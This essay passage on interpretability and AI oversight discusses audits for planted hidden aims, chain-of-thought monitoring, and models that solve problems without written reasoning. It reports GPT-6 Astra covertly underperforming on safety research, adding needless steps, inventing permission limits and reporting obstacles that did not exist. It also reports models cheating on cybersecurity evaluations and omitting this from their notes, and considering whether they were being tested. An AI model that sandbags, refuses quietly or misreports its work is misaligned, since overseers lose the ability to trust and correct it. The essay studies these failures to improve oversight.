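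An organisation can already store the input, model version, settings and output of each decision, so that investigators can run it again and change one thing at a time. Like a flight recorder, this record wouldn't explain a failure by itself, but investigators could use it to test their explanations. For a credit score, the record would take up very little space, and it could show a court which assessment the phone company had received.

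## Auditing a language model for a hidden aim

CK knew which decision she wanted explained, but developers who worry about the safety of a language model usually don't, because they want to know whether it will do something harmful that it hasn't done yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that developers will struggle to find this out unless they can look inside the model.

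Amodei says a model could develop a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it, because nobody plans the structure that training produces. Watching how the model behaves is a weak check on this, since a deceptive model might behave well in tests. Amodei compares relying on such tests to asking someone whether he is a terrorist and trusting the answer, which may be useful but isn't reliable.

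Newer models have made this problem more pressing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to the newsletter Transformer, the outside testers Apollo Research had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that this made their tests less useful.

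Amodei also argues that opacity makes it hard to show whether the danger is real. In 2025 he saw no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in real-world use, and he thought this was because nobody could catch a model planning to do so. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. Better tools could prove either group wrong, but no experiment could disprove Harman's claim about withdrawal.

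Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan that would find most of a model's faults before its release. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious and expected reliable scans of very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, which would be before the scans were ready.

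To gain time, he wanted more researchers to join the field and the United States to keep advanced chips from China. He opposed laws that would require scans, because nobody yet knew what such a law should ask companies to do. (He has a commercial interest in the subject, which he doesn't hide. Anthropic hopes to apply interpretability in industries that need explanations for decisions.)

### A flaw planted on purpose

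Anthropic had recently tried the idea on a small scale. A red team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model. Amodei reports that more than one blue team succeeded, and that some made good use of interpretability tools.

In an experiment like this, the red team knows what it planted, so it can mark each diagnosis right or wrong. Most research on features and circuits has no known answer to check against. When Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rhyme ready at the line break, for example, they had to test their account by changing the model. Researchers can also use such games to compare tools. In December 2025 AISI published the results of one that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one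 can.

The blue teams had no complete explanation of the model. Amodei says that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had catalogued at most about 3% of the model's concepts. This estimate assumes that each feature corresponds to a real concept, which critics of the method dispute, but nobody thinks the catalogue was complete. So people can find a particular fault in a model they mostly don't understand.

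Still, a developer who is about to release a model has a harder task. The blue teams knew that something was wrong, so they had reason to keep looking until they found it. A developer who doesn't know whether a model has a fault must decide when to stop looking. People had also trained the fault into the blue teams' model on purpose. A tendency that arises as a by-product of other training might leave fainter or more scattered traces, and a game with planted faults can't show how often auditors would miss it. Amodei also doesn't say whether the successful teams would have failed without interpretability tools.

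### What it takes to rule a fault out

Write H(p) for the claim that a model has the fault p. An auditor might want to establish either of these:

- ∃p H(p): the model has some fault;
- ∀p ¬H(p): the model has none of the possible faults.

One successful audit proves that audits can find a hidden aim, but not that they would find every possible fault, including those nobody has thought of. A company that releases a model because an audit found nothing is relying on something close to that stronger claim.

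An audit can make it more probable, though not certain, that a language model has no hidden aim, even if nobody fully understands the model. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and that an audit catches 80 of these and raises a false alarm about 45 of the other 900. The remaining 875 models pass, and 20 of them have a hidden aim. Passing the audit therefore lowers the chance that a model has a hidden aim from 10% to about 2.3%.

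But the auditors probably measured their success rate on planted aims. If they catch 80% of those but only 30% of aims that arise by themselves, 70 of the 925 models that pass (7.6%) have a hidden aim. That rate is not much better than it would be without the audit.

Regulators would like companies to be able to show that dangerous mechanisms are absent. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls this "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights anyone can download. This standard is stricter than Anthropic's goal, since a tool could detect most problems without showing that none remain. But with 2027 only weeks away, the paper's assessment gives little reason to expect that the scan Amodei described will be ready on time.

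Complete understanding of a model would be enough to rule out faults, but an auditor might only need to be able to inspect every part of it, without understanding everything there. The error nodes in Anthropic's graphs mark parts that can't be inspected. An auditor could tolerate them much more easily on a prompt about rhymes than on a disguised request for malware, where they obscured the source of Haiku's refusal. For safety, where the gaps in people's understanding are may therefore matter more than how much of the model they understand.

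### Worse work on safety research

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was oddly unhelpful with safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project, on sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes it at length, and *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a fuller account of the search for a cause.

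The researchers tested their suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. The two tasks in each pair had the same technical content, but different names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

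They then left out certain runs to see how much of the gap remained:

| Runs included | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 |
| Also leaving out runs where Astra wrote that it would withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also leaving out runs where Astra wrote of any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Open refusals and stated decisions to hold back explain little of the gap. The gap nearly disappeared only when the researchers left out every run in which Astra had expressed some doubt about the task. This doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work, because something else in the model could have produced both. But over-caution would also explain why the gap grew by half when the researchers told Astra to be careful.

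Employees' everyday requests showed a similar pattern. In 0.25% of requests about safety and 0.11% of those about capabilities, Astra wrote that it would withhold help without telling the user. It probably withheld help more often than this, since most of the gap in the experiment came from runs without any such statement.

OpenAI looked for the cause in two stages of training. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program grades the model's attempts and training makes the better-graded ones more likely. The gap was close to zero early in this stage and grew to 6 points. In some tests, one grader scored doing less without saying so above both openly refusing and completing the task, but the researchers couldn't establish that this grader caused the gap.

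The other suspected cause was a set of example answers. Models trained on it were more likely to invent limits on their permissions, or to stop work and give safety as the reason. The gap disappeared when the researchers subtracted the changes this dataset produces from Astra's weights. But an intervention can remove a behaviour without revealing its cause, and further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone could explain Astra's behaviour. OpenAI never found the exact cause, even though it had full technical access.

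The researchers found no sign in Astra's written reasoning of a plan to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. They consider excessive caution the simplest explanation, though they can't exclude motives that Astra didn't write down. Nanda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought caution hardly excused Astra's behaviour, because a well-behaved model would have told the user that it didn't want to help. Nate Soares of MIRI, an organisation that works on the risks of AI, took the surprise as a sign that developers have no idea what happens inside their models. That seems too strong, because OpenAI knew which kind of task had suffered, at which stage of training the gap had grown, and one change to the weights that removed it.

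Each of these answered a specific question, and none required a full account of Astra. The weakness is that OpenAI began investigating only because members of staff complained. Its automatic monitors had not flagged the behaviour as a problem. If Astra also did worse work for, say, weapons manufacturers, someone would have to suspect it first and then write another set of paired tasks.

Knowing the mechanism would help here, because it would tell researchers where else to look. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which gave them reason to expect trouble with labels on many objects besides apples. This is a good argument for finding out why a model behaves badly as well as when. But researchers would need to explain only one mechanism and could leave most of the model unexplained.

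### Notes that a model writes before it answers

OpenAI learned about Astra's doubts from its written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model can write notes before it answers, and it then computes each new word partly from those notes. The notes are therefore better evidence than Haiku's story about carrying the 1, which it wrote after answering. Developers now typically have one AI system read another's notes and check its actions, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer notes reveal more, and that a monitor that can read the notes does far better than one that sees only actions and final outputs.

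But a model can use information without mentioning it in its notes, and researchers can test for this without looking inside the model. In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It then answers them again, each with a hint in favour of an option it didn't choose the first time, such as a remark that a professor prefers C. It changes 300 answers to the hinted option and 40 to one of the two remaining options.

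The hint gave no reason for those 40 changes, so they show how often the model changes its mind by chance, which is about 20 times per option. That leaves about 280 changes to the hinted option that the hint probably caused. If the notes admit to using the hint in 112 of these cases, they are faithful about it 40% of the time. With n options, a changes to the hinted option and b changes to the others, the estimate is:

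changes caused by the hint ≈ a − b/(n − 2)

A low score shows that the notes leave out something that affected the answer. A high score is less informative, since a model could mention hints from professors but not other influences. Like the paired coding tasks, this kind of test covers only what someone thought to test for.

AISI found serious omissions in a more realistic setting. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes how the institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five cheated, meaning they broke a stated rule or took a shortcut the task didn't allow. They often didn't discuss this in their notes, and some wrote almost nothing at the step where they cheated. When AISI asked afterwards, the models both admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think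 they were trying to deceive anyone, although some considered in their notes whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Notes can be useful even when they leave out the decision. Astra rarely wrote that it would hold back, but the passing doubts in its notes were enough to identify the runs that accounted for most of the gap. A monitor that looked only for stated bad intentions would have missed those runs.

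Researchers had long expected models to give incomplete accounts of themselves. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of people who had published AI research, only 20% of the 912 who answered thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The typical answer was a chance of between 10% and 40%. But the typical respondent saw about an even chance that people in 2043 could trust at least some leading systems to explain their actions accurately, so most apparently didn't think the problem was permanent.

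### Forty-minute problems without notes

Models are also becoming less dependent on writing out their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's tests of new models and conclude that many properties that help people catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. As 凤凰网 reports, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI had tested solved only problems that would take about six minutes or less.

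Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning has doubled roughly every year. At that rate, going from six minutes to 40 would take log₂(40/6), or about 2.7 years. This check is rough because the two groups may not have used comparable tasks, but Astra seems to be well ahead of the trend.

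Greater ability is only part of the reason models write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI studied its own models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and also blamed their architecture, their training and the wish to save computation, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. OpenAI had found earlier that a fairly small model that reasons at length in writing can sometimes do as well as a stronger one that writes less. The small model's work is easier to check, but it needs more computation, which a company handling millions of requests may not want to pay for. To that extent, the loss of written reasoning is a company's choice, like a lender's choice of an unreadable scoring model.

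A researcher at a leading AI company, whom *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes anonymously, describes three milestones in the loss of understanding. One is that people can't understand how a model works at all. Another is that it no longer reasons in writing that people can follow. The last is that it does things it couldn't explain to anyone however hard it tried, just as a ten-year-old couldn't follow an explanation of how today's models work. (Ten-year-olds grow up, so the comparison doesn't quite describe something permanent.)

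AISI's result is a step towards the second of these milestones, but it isn't evidence for the third. A student who solves a problem in her head may well be able to explain the solution afterwards. A model's unwritten reasoning also doesn't withdraw in Harman's sense, because the steps take place in activations that its developers can record. The difficulty is working out what they mean.

That difficulty is urgent because developers rely heavily on models' written reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Written reasoning can help with all three. Transformer reports that when OpenAI released Astra, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said the ability to monitor this reasoning has "no good substitute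 now". OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, also concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for bad behaviour that is hard to hide or that takes a lot of reasoning. When the behaviour takes less reasoning, auditors would have to rely much more on interpretability, whose best-known successes are with far easier problems. For example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku, without writing out any steps, added 36 and 59, which a student can do in a few seconds.
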